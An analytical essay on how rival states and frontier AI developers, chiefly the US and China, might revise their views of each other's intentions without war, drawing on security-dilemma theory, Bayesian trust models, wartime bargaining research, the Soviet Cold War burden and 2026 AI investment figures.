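# How Rival States and AI Developers Revise Their View of Each Other's Intentions Without a War

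## Threat perception and the rivalry over AI

Threat perception is a state's estimate of how much harm a rival could do to it and how likely the rival is to want to. Governments act on that estimate when they set military budgets, sign or refuse treaties, and decide which technologies to withhold from a rival. The estimate can stay fixed for decades, but war often unsettles it, because fighting shows who is stronger, inflicts losses on both sides, and discredits the policies that led to it.

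The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence, and each worries about what the other would do with a lead. They have not fought a war over it. In other rivalries, war has led states to revise their views of each other. If either country is to revise its view without a war, something else has to prompt the change.

Much of the two countries' AI capability belongs to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. An official in Beijing who wants to know what the United States might do with advanced AI therefore has to form a view of several companies as well as the White House. Those companies are also forming views of one another.

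### Capability and intention

A state can misjudge its rival's capabilities or intentions. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, separates these two errors. They differ because capabilities can usually be checked by counting something. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, the intelligence estimate of 1961 found four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The error had already sped up an American building programme, but a reliable count could correct it.

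AI complicates even this easier half of the problem. Software is harder to verify than missiles, and the same article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings as saying that a state can fake an advance fairly easily. A rival might then spend heavily to match a capability that does not exist.

A rival's intentions are harder to judge than its capabilities. The political scientist Robert Jervis treated an intention as the way a state feels it would act across a wide range of future situations. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) noted that most such dispositions never become worked-out plans. A government may not know how it would act until the moment comes, so even a spy who copied every file in a ministry might not find the answer. Washington and Beijing probably have not settled what each would do with AI far stronger than the other's. Even a correct reading of a state's intentions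 can become outdated, since today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

The evidence also tends to fit more than one interpretation. Jervis compared this to looking at a ball with one eye shut, when a nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can make the same pattern on the retina. Something similar happened over Taiwan at the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. The American defence secretary said that his country's policy had not changed and that China's apparently had, while the Chinese defence minister blamed Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders for changing the status quo. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) use this exchange in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* to show how two governments can watch the same events and each conclude that the other acted first.

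Decision-makers mostly fit evidence like that to what they already believe. Jervis warned against calling this irrational. Nobody could hold a theory if every stray fact overturned it. Churchill was right about Hitler because his own fixed view happened to be correct, not because he weighed each Nazi action with an open mind. So there is no reason to expect a state to abandon its view of a rival after one friendly gesture, and doing so would not obviously be wise.

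### The security dilemma

Two states may arm against each other even if neither wants to attack, because many of the steps that make one state safer make another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. Bars on a householder's windows frighten only burglars, but a navy built for protection can also threaten other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that could do that could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but pointed out that the Royal Navy had been able to threaten German trade and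 colonies all along.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Robert Work, an American deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed military decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. A state that automates to keep pace gives its rival the same reason to automate. Both could end up with forces that move too fast for anyone to control, without either gaining an advantage.

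In 1949, at a Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and he quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt, which excluded the possibility that the Soviet government was simply afraid. That possibility is the basis of what scholars call the spiral model, in which pressure on a frightened rival provokes the hostility it was meant to prevent.

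The opposing view, the deterrence model, draws on Britain's appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler wanted only limited and legitimate changes, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its place, but against the actual Germany, Jervis wrote, it "helped destroy Europe". The two models are similar in form, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show. In both, a state picks a policy expecting the rival to comply and is wrong about the rival. The models differ on which policy backfires.

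Neither model, then, can guide policy until somebody has decided what sort of rival the other side is. Jervis saw this in the Cold War debate as early as 1968. He thought the two camps disagreed about Soviet intentions, not really about values or methods of analysis.

Those opinions could change without a Soviet–American war. By the mid-1970s, according to a survey Jervis cites, 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. The later beliefs were not necessarily more accurate.

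### When a peaceful state holds back

A British army memorandum of 1903 considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it favoured building. Jervis pointed out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

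Two states each choose whether to race or hold back, which gives four possible outcomes. A state receives R if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it alone holds back. A peaceful state prefers shared restraint to racing alone (R > T), but if its rival races, it prefers to race too (P > S). A predatory state prefers to race whatever its rival does. A state's preferences are its "type", which its rival cannot see.

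Now let p be the probability, in a peaceful state's eyes, that its rival is peaceful too and will hold back. Holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Setting one against the other gives the rule. The state holds back when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A side loses P − S by trusting a predatory rival, and R − T by racing against a rival that would have held back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same rule in different notation, as the maximum level of mistrust at which peace can last.

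If R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −2, the threshold is 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75. A state that sincerely wants restraint will therefore race if it thinks its rival is only 70 percent likely to want it too. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The trust required depends heavily on how bad it is to be exploited, which Jervis considered the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If S, the payoff from being exploited, falls from −2 to −8, the threshold rises to 0.9. It therefore matters whether AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep the lead. Researchers dispute whether it could, but the trust a government requires rises even if it only takes the possibility seriously.

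The harm from racing together has the opposite effect. Scharre describes how the American V-22 aircraft programme, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. If rushed AI systems would hurt both sides, P is lower, and reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers the threshold to about 0.67. More danger may not always mean more cooperation, though. Jervis also observed that when mutual failure becomes the worst outcome for everyone, each side may try to exploit the other's fear of it by refusing to give way.

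The state's belief p that its rival is peaceful can also change, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to be peaceful, and the rival then does something that peaceful states do 90 percent of the time and predatory states do 20 percent of the time. The probability that the rival is peaceful and performs the act is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that it is predatory and performs the act is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The state's new belief is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, the point at which it will hold back.

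The increase in that calculation depends on the gap between 90 and 20 percent. If predatory states performed the same act 60 percent of the time, the belief would rise only to 0.5 and the state would go on racing. An act is more persuasive the more expensive or risky it would be for a predatory state to copy. The result also depends on the prior. If the prior were 0.1, the original act would raise the belief to only 0.33.

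Even a belief above the threshold does not guarantee restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that each state must trust the other. If everyone knows that one state is peaceful but that state doubts its rival, it races out of caution, and the rival, foreseeing this, races as well. Beijing could be certain that Washington is peaceful, and both would still race if Washington doubted Beijing. Even when trust is high on both sides, both may still race, since each will race if it expects the other to.

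Restraint can be easier to justify when one side moves first. The rule above assumes that both sides choose at once. If one moves first and a peaceful rival matches what it sees, racing earns the first mover only P, because the rival will race in reply. With the same invented payoffs, the belief required for restraint drops from 0.75 to 0.5. It rises to about 0.56 if the rival mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten.

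Misreading a rival's move does more damage over many rounds. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated model, two peaceful states eventually learn the truth about each other as long as both know when one of them has misread a move. If misreadings stay private, the two states can fall into permanent conflict, even when misreadings are rare. The model assumes that players care only about the current round, and most governments are less short-sighted than that. Still, Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misreading is more likely where actions are hard to observe, such as in covert and cyber operations. Much of AI development is similarly hard to observe.

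### Is it an arms race?

Politicians and journalists commonly call the competition over AI an arms race. Scharre objects that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with mostly civilian uses, rather than a weapon. He also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defines an arms race as abnormally fast growth in two rivals' military spending. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent. One estimate for fiscal year 2020 put American defence research spending on AI at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre concludes that spending on this scale is too small to count as an arms race, and he prefers the term "security dilemma".

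The figure is for 2020 and doesn't show what either country spends now. A more basic problem with counting military spending is that private companies make most of the investment in AI. Scharre anticipated this objection and replied that adding private money would make the contest look even less like an arms race, since little of it goes into weapons.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on what counts as arming. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes three kinds of arms race. A latent race is over the resources that make power possible, such as semiconductors, computing power and talent. A conventional race is over usable military forces, and an existential race is over what each side believes to be the survival of the nation or regime. The thesis finds elements of all three in the rivalry between the United States and China but classes it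 as mainly latent. On this view, a contest over chips can be an arms race even while the military budget for AI is still small.

Surprisingly, the thesis also associates latent races most closely with paths to war, and holds that existential races can give rivals a reason to cooperate. Its evidence includes historical case studies, which can show that such a path exists but are a weak guide to how often states take it.

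The two works nearly agree on the danger of the phrase "arms race". The thesis holds that calling the competition an arms race helps to bring one about, and Scharre urges governments to avoid the phrase because it encourages them to cut corners on testing. The decision rule shows how the phrase could lead to a race, since two peaceful states will race if each expects the other to. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German one. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler had decided in June 1942 against a crash programme, so Germany was not racing to build a bomb.

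"Security dilemma" is the safer term for the present rivalry because it does not require deciding what counts as a weapon. A data centre can serve a bank or an army, and a rival looking from outside has to guess which.

American and Chinese forces fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and old wars can feed later mistrust. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research which found that African exposure to conflict between 1400 and 1700 predicts lower trust today, though that work concerns populations within a continent rather than two governments. But the Korean War could not show how either country would behave with a lead in AI. "Without prior conflict" here means only that no war has tested either side in the present contest. When the two governments agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI, neither had evidence from such a war about the other.

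## How war changes what rivals believe

A government at war learns things about its enemy that it could not have learned beforehand. Political scientists have built a theory of war on that fact, and the theory gives a benchmark for peacetime methods that might reveal the same things.

War kills people and destroys property on both sides, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it in advance without fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that they fight because each side expects to win, and at least one of them is wrong. On this view, a war continues until the fighting shows at least one side that it was too optimistic.

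### Learning by fighting

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) formally models how that correction could work. Two states dispute how to divide a stream of benefits and take turns making offers. Whenever one refuses an offer, they fight a battle over one of a fixed number of military objectives, and the fighting harms both. A state that captures every objective gets the whole stream. If both states know the odds of winning each battle, the first offer reflects those odds and the other side accepts it without a fight.

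Fighting starts when one state does not know its odds of winning. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that it thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, and that it would win 70, 50 or 30 percent of its battles respectively. By Bayes' rule, one defeat raises the probability that the opponent is strong from 33 to 47 percent, and three defeats in a row raise it to 69 percent. Even then, there is about a 5 percent chance that the opponent is weak and has been lucky.

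A state can learn more from an opponent's response to an offer than from a battle. The same state could open with terms so poor that only a weak opponent would accept them. If the opponent refuses, the state can rule out weakness at once, which three defeats did not let it do. A weak opponent might refuse as a bluff, but it would then have to fight a battle it would probably lose, and repeated losses would reveal its weakness. Slantchev therefore describes battlefield evidence as noisy but hard to fake, and evidence from negotiations as precise but open to manipulation.

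The argument that states learn from each other's offers is weaker than it first looked. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations: A Correction* (Slantchev 2006) acknowledges a mistake in the original proof. An opponent of middling strength that is patient enough may copy the extreme demands of a strong one, because revealing its strength would get it a worse deal. The other side learns nothing from such a demand, so its beliefs change only with the next battle, though it can still test the opponent with its next offer. Negotiation remains informative, but it may take longer than Slantchev had claimed.

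In this account the war can end once both sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they don't agree on who will win. Two governments that both give the invader a 60 percent chance of winning can find terms that each prefers to more fighting, which would help explain why most wars end in a settlement before either army collapses. Slantchev, unlike Blainey, argues that a weak state may rationally start a war it expects to lose if its opponent overestimates its strength and will make concessions to end the war early.

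*Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell, 2004) also treats war as a damaging process during which either state may collapse. In the model, a state may be uncertain about the distribution of power or about how burdensome its opponent finds fighting. A state that finds fighting less burdensome will hold out for longer, so war can reveal resolve (how much a state will suffer to get what it wants) as well as strength.

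Rivals may learn slowly from war. Fearon and Jin (2021) show in *Armed Conflict Bargaining* that when the private information concerns military capability, a war can last a long time even if the two sides can exchange offers often. In standard economic models of haggling between a buyer and a seller, by contrast, frequent offers tend to produce a deal soon.

### What fighting does not reveal

Battles are poor evidence about whether a rival would hold back if given the chance. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its enemy has limited aims and a 60 percent chance that it wants total conquest. If both kinds of enemy would win battles equally often, the state should still put the chance of limited aims at 40 percent after losing ten battles in a row.

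Between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials tried to reach a settlement that would have kept the Taliban in power. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel 2018) uses the failure of those talks as an example of uncertainty that communication alone could not resolve. Fighting may not resolve such uncertainty either. When one side doubts how far the other wants to conquer it, beliefs in the paper's model do not converge as they usually do. Some opponents with different aims keep behaving alike, so the other side cannot tell them apart and the war lasts longer.

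Even an accurate view of a rival's present aims may not be enough for peace. A commitment problem arises when a state cannot make a promise believable because it may later gain by breaking it. In 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany, along with its border fortifications. Slantchev cites this as a concession that made military victory easier for Germany, which took over the rest of the Czech lands the following March. The 2003 model excludes such cases because any agreement in it is final.

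Commitment problems can also lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it does not trust what a rival will do once it grows stronger. More information cannot solve this problem, since the two sides may already agree about everything that can be known today. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, points out that a war caused solely by a commitment problem would end only when one side defeated the other, or when something outside the war, such as a third party, made an agreement enforceable. Most interstate wars end in negotiated settlements, so wars with this cause alone are probably uncommon.

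Mixed cases are easier to find. Fearon suggests that Saddam Hussein saw a problem of this kind in American demands for inspection. On this account, Saddam believed that inspectors with enough access to convince Washington that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction would also help Washington undermine his regime, for instance by showing his enemies at home that he had no such weapons. The United States could not commit itself to not using inspections this way.

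Correct beliefs about strength and resolve make peace easier but do not guarantee it. Slantchev (2003) shows in *The Power to Hurt* that two fully informed states may still fight a costly war, even though some agreements would leave both better off.

Even a war would be a poor way to find out what a rival would do with an AI lead that it may not have yet.

### How rivalries end

A rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states treat each other as threatening competitors. It can outlive several wars, so a theory of how one war ends does not explain how a rivalry ends. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classify 63 as enduring, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan.

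Such rivalries seem to need a major shock before they end. Goertz and Diehl (1995), in *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, started from the idea that only a dramatic change in the two states' surroundings can break a stable hostile relationship. They compared the dates on which rivalries began and ended with the dates of large political shocks: world wars, territorial changes, shifts in the international distribution of power, civil wars and national independence. They also used event history analysis, a statistical method for studying how long something lasts and what precedes its end.

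Goertz and Diehl concluded that shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for a rivalry to end. Roughly, rivalries tended not to end without a shock, but a shock did not guarantee that a rivalry would end. World wars, civil wars and national independence had the strongest effects. All of these can happen without the two rivals fighting each other, although a world war often leads them to fight. Territorial changes and shifts in power had weaker effects, which is discouraging for AI because a shift in power is one of the more likely shocks there.

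Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration*, tested shocks alongside rival explanations, including security concerns, democracy, changes of regime and the importance of the disputed issue. The study used 63 enduring rivalries and estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that a rivalry still under way will end in the next short period. In the Weibull form of the model,

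h(t) ∝ t^(k − 1)

where t is the age of the rivalry and k is a number that the researcher estimates from the data. If k is 1, age makes no difference. If k were 2, a rivalry forty years old would be twice as likely to end in the coming year as one twenty years old, other things being equal. Bennett found that the hazard did rise strongly with age.

Bennett found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of a rivalry ending. The results for shocks and security concerns depended on how Bennett measured them, and some relationships differed before and after the Second World War. This weakens the case that shocks end rivalries but does not rule it out. A shock might end a rivalry by bringing down a government, and a statistical model could then show the change of government as the cause.

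There is no agreed figure for how many rivalries ended without a war between the two parties, largely because scholars disagree about what counts as a rivalry. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, reports totals ranging from 34 to 290. Three researchers compared six data sets and found only 23 rivalries that appeared in all six. One of Bennett's definitions requires five military disputes over 25 years. The political scientist William Thompson looks instead at whether governments perceive each other as threats, so two states can be rivals without ever fighting. A list that includes only pairs with repeated military disputes will contain few peaceful histories.

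Some rivalries have ended without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and their rivalry ended while Moscow was retreating abroad and changing at home. Britain and the United States last fought in 1815, and their rivalry ended early in the twentieth century, when Britain faced stronger challengers.

Chile and Peru made peace in 1929 after shocks from diplomatic failure and domestic upheaval, more than forty years after their last war. In Cox's account, Peru had just lost an arbitration to Chile over the dispute, and its president, Augusto Leguía, had already driven the opponents of a settlement out of government. Chile then embarrassed itself by obstructing a plebiscite it had supported. It was also isolated after staying out of the First World War, and its poorer classes were pressing for a share of power. The turmoil brought General Carlos Ibáñez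 to power, and he signed the agreement.

### From shock to settlement

For most of the Cold War, analysts and policymakers assumed that the division between East and West would last, and its end surprised them. *How Rivalries End* (Rasler, Thompson, and Ganguly 2013) describes such endings as a sequence. A shock first makes leaders doubt that their policy is working. They then change their expectations, either about the rival or about what further hostility can achieve. If they make a conciliatory move, the rival has to reciprocate. Later exchanges have to reinforce the new expectations, or the next bad incident may bring back the old ones.

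The sequence can fail at any of these points. Leaders may explain the shock away, or change their minds but get no response from their rival. The four steps are also open to wide interpretation. Broader versions of the model link twenty more elements to them, so these versions can fit many different histories and are hard to refute.

Egypt and Israel took twelve years to go through the steps. Cox finds that Egypt's defeat in the Six-Day War of 1967, combined with serious problems at home, allowed President Nasser to remove hard-line opponents from his government, along with many officials who rejected any negotiation with Israel. Israel, which had won, did not reciprocate until after the war of October 1973. It won that war too, but the strength of the Arab armies surprised its officials, and several years of economic trouble began in Israel at the same time. The two states then signed two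 disengagement agreements, the Camp David Accords and, in 1979, a peace treaty.

Cox argues that a state revises its policy towards a rival after failing both abroad and at home. These failures strengthen the officials who favour compromise and leave hard-liners less able to stop them. Such "doves" can include people like Moshe Dayan, a war hero who wanted to keep Israel militarily strong but was one of the first members of its government to support an interim agreement with Egypt.

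Syria also fought in 1967 and 1973 but did not make peace. After its 1967 defeat, the relatively moderate Hafiz al-Asad won a power struggle against the more radical Salah Jadid, and Syrian policy softened. Yet Syria and Israel got no further than a disengagement agreement, because they never found terms that both could accept. Cox therefore treats the double failure as necessary for peace but not sufficient. The evidence comes from four closely studied rivalries, which cannot show how common the pattern is. A failure is also easier to identify as decisive once one knows how the rivalry ended.

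### War can harden enmity

War often has the opposite effect from the one this account requires. Goertz and Diehl linked political shocks to both the start and the end of rivalries, so a war that ends one rivalry may start another. Cox also cites Zeev Maoz and Ben Mor's finding that rival states often learn the wrong lessons from their experience.

Fighting can make a settlement harder to reach even while it supplies information. According to an older theory that Slantchev discusses, war hinders bargaining because the winning side keeps raising its demands. In Slantchev's own model, the winner of a battle both learns something about its opponent and asks for more. Losing doesn't always make a state more willing to settle, either. Slantchev contrasts Britain, where the retreat from Dunkirk in 1940 strengthened the will to fight, with France, where defeat a few weeks later did not.

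War is an unreliable way to make one state's view of another more accurate, and it does enormous harm. A peaceful substitute therefore doesn't have to work as well as the bargaining theory alone would suggest.

### The separate jobs that war does

When war changes a rival's beliefs, it does so in several ways at once, while a peacetime event might work in only one of them. None of these directly shows what a rival would do with a future advantage.

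War provides persuasive evidence of relative power because a weak army cannot fake repeated victories. A peacetime measure of strength needs to be just as hard to fake. Military parades and companies' announcements about their newest AI models are easier to fake.

War also inflicts losses, which make a government ask whether the dispute is worth continuing. Losses make behaviour informative too, since Slantchev argues that the willingness to bear them distinguishes one type of opponent from another. Rivals can accumulate losses without fighting each other, through military spending and commitments abroad, as the Soviet Union did before its retreat.

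Defeat can remove leaders or discredit their policies. The people who end a war are often not the ones who began it, especially on the losing side, and a new government can drop an old policy without admitting its own mistake. A leader who survives can blame colleagues. Elections, coups and revolutions can also bring in a new government. Ibáñez, for example, came to power without a war against Peru and could make an agreement that his predecessors had not made.

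Finally, war forces officials to reconsider a rival, which they may otherwise go years without seriously doing. Cox makes a related criticism of formal models of trust-building, which explain how a costly signal could reassure a rival but not why a leader would decide to send one. The models also don't explain why the rival would pay attention to it. Israel had several years to respond to Egypt's overtures before the October 1973 war, and it responded afterward.

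## Accumulated costs

Rivals that never fight still pay every year for weapons, research and allies, and one of them may eventually decide that the contest isn't worth another year of spending. That decision can end a race even if neither side has changed its mind about the other.

### When another year is not worth its price

A contest of endurance is a choice that a government makes again each year. Let V be the value of winning, h the chance that one more year of racing brings victory, c the cost of that year, and r any income that the racing itself produces. Going on makes sense when

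hV > c − r

Suppose a state has an 8 percent chance each year of winning a prize worth 100 (the figures are invented). Another year of racing is then worth 8, so the state should stop if that year costs 10. But if the technology also earns 6 a year from sales, the net cost falls to 4 and the state keeps racing, although neither the prize nor the odds have changed.

Money already spent does not appear in the rule. Past costs matter indirectly, because debt and neglected investment can make the next year more expensive. Many years without a win are also evidence that winning was never likely. Suppose the state first thought its yearly chance of winning was equally likely to be 15 percent or 1 percent, which averages 8 percent. After nine years without victory, Bayes' rule lowers that average to about 3.8 percent, so even a net cost of 4 is too much.

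Fear of losing can keep the race going. If a rival's victory would mean a loss of 100, and another year of racing also cuts the rival's chance of winning that year from 8 to 5 percent, the year is worth an extra 3. That brings its total value to 11, which is more than the original cost of 10 even without commercial income.

### Costs and beliefs

Rising costs make a state want to compete less, but they change its rival's beliefs only if the rival can see the costs or the retreat they cause.

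Seeing these costs might even encourage the rival. A government that learns its opponent is close to exhaustion will think its own chance of winning has gone up. In the example, a rise from 8 to 12 percent would justify paying the 10 that the government had been about to refuse. A state under strain therefore has a motive to hide it.

The Soviet Union did hide its defence burden, though for a different reason. In December 1988 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced at the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. According to Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, then considered publishing the true burden to head off criticism at home. Gorbachev refused, arguing that anyone who knew the real figure would find the cuts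 absurdly small.

The CIA calculated that the cost of the Soviet Union's global position more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. Critics have long accused the agency and Western economists of missing how badly the Soviet economy was doing, a charge that *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) re-examines. Even a perfect estimate would not have settled what the Soviet Union intended, since a poor state can still be aggressive.

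### The Soviet burden

Apart from the war years, the Soviet economy grew quickly from the 1920s to the 1960s. Growth then slowed steadily until the mid-1970s, when it fell sharply. Brooks and Wohlforth find that the growth rate halved between 1975 and 1980, a fall that took Britain a generation before the First World War. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy was much larger than the Soviet one and grew about one percentage point a year faster. On CIA figures, which many economists consider too high, Soviet output as a share of American output peaked at 57 percent in 1970.

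Defence took roughly 15 to 20 percent of Soviet GDP in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. Foreign aid took another 2 percent, by the Communist Party's estimate. Moscow also traded energy and raw materials to its Eastern European allies for goods that were mostly worse than those it could have bought on the world market. Little of this spending produced income to offset it.

The technology gap made further spending less likely to help. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers and the United States nearly 8.7 million. Soviet officers worried about the weapons that American microelectronics would soon make possible. Some wanted a crash programme like the one that had built Soviet thermonuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s, but the economy had been growing fast enough then to pay for it. Meanwhile, Western companies had begun to share the cost and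 risk of research through international alliances that had no Soviet members.

Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race, "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

### Did costs or ideas decide the retreat?

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these pressures largely explain why Moscow gave up its old foreign policy. Timing is their best evidence. Gorbachev's five-year plan for 1986–90 raised military spending, and he at first approved an escalation of the war in Afghanistan and more arms for allies in the developing world. He apparently expected a reviving economy to pay for all this. Instead, the budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 percent in 1988, and his proposals became radical only around then. Gorbachev was leader throughout, so a change of leader cannot by itself explain the change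 of policy.

Hard-liners are useful witnesses because they felt the economic pressure but resisted the new ideas. Conservative officials such as Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov also favoured cutting the cost of the empire. The American general and scholar William Odom found that senior Soviet officers, in interviews and memoirs, all described military spending as more than the economy could bear. This evidence is imperfect, since officers may find it easier to say afterwards that the country could not afford the contest than that it chose to give it up.

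The opposing argument is that a state short of money can respond in several ways, such as squeezing its consumers or using force while it still can. On this view, a crisis discredits the old policy, but intellectuals and leaders decide what replaces it. An article in Russia in Global Affairs calls Gorbachev the most important precipitating cause of the Cold War's end, but accepts that he accelerated a decline already under way. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, quotes the scholar David Shumaker's observation that earlier Soviet leaders had responded very differently to similar pressures.

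Brooks and Wohlforth have a partial answer to this. Earlier Soviet leaders had already begun to economise, and in 1980–81 they ruled out sending troops into Poland because the Soviet Union could not afford it. Russia had traditionally responded to falling behind in technology by squeezing consumers, but this had become far more expensive because Western companies now spread their research and production across many countries. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the new ideas resulted largely from these costs.

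Forsberg's own comparison is harder to explain by costs. Gorbachev let a united Germany join NATO but did not give Japan the Kurile Islands, which Japan had long claimed, even though Moscow had more at stake in Germany and a deal with Japan promised high rewards. The economic trouble was much the same in both disputes, and Gorbachev was the leader in both, so the difference is also hard to explain by his ideas alone. Forsberg attributes it to trust, which grew between Moscow and Bonn but not between Moscow and Tokyo. But two cases can't rule out other explanations. East Germany was collapsing, which left Moscow with few ways to resist, and nothing comparable was happening in the Kuriles.

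The evidence that costs mattered is strongest on why Moscow stopped competing in the old way and weaker on how it retreated. Wohlforth himself, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, considers a simple contrast between ideology and power too crude. Costs could likewise push Washington or Beijing out of an AI race without determining whether that government negotiated, cut back quietly or did something reckless.

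### The bill for AI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The broker JM Financial expects about $935 billion in 2027 (NDTV Profit, *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*, 2026).

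These sums are a poor proxy for a defence budget because they include ordinary cloud services, and because the four companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. They are also small compared with the Soviet burden. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so even $740 billion is less than 3 percent of it.

Unlike the Soviet military, AI developers also have paying customers. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its first public sale of shares. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201 percent of revenue to 55 percent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, between April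 and June.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that investors could swap for shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. A rival who took the full net loss as a sign of exhaustion would have been badly wrong.

Less is known about OpenAI's finances. A source told Reuters that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and that it expected $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

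This revenue corresponds to the 6 in the invented example, but adding up every company's sales would overstate it. Anthropic buys computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so some of its costs are also counted as their income. The companies that build the data centres are also under more strain than Anthropic's accounts suggest. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. Google's cloud sales more than doubled, but growth slowed in its search business, which helps pay for AI, partly because users were reading AI summaries instead of clicking on links.

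Long contracts make it harder to stop. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of computing power that it largely cannot cancel. The endurance rule should count only the costs that stopping would avoid. If a state must pay 7 of its yearly cost of 10 whatever it decides, stopping saves only 3, so the state continues a race worth 8 even without commercial income.

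Shortages can slow the race in a different way, because a company that cannot get electricity, memory chips or finished buildings has to spend less than it wants to. In October Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Revenue at SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, rose 328 percent, which is consistent with scarce and expensive memory, though the increase could also reflect larger sales volumes. These shortages raise the cost of competing. They also make spending figures harder to interpret, because a cut caused by late deliveries, like Microsoft's, can look like restraint.

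### Who pays

The Soviet government decided how much to spend on the rivalry, and the spending strained its own budget. In the United States, companies make most decisions about AI spending, but investors provide much of the money, and people who live near data centres may pay through their electricity bills.

Investors became much less willing to pay for AI during November 2026. On 19 November, Anthropic completed share sales worth more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week. By 25 November, the yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had reached almost 18 percent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

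Voters were pushing back too. In the midterm elections that month, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres favoured restrictions. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, promised to let companies finish data centres that already had permits. She wanted later ones to pay tax and avoid raising household electricity prices, according to *中期选举撕开AI交易“深渊”，万亿美元资本开支叙事面临清算时刻* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Such rules would move costs from residents back to the companies.

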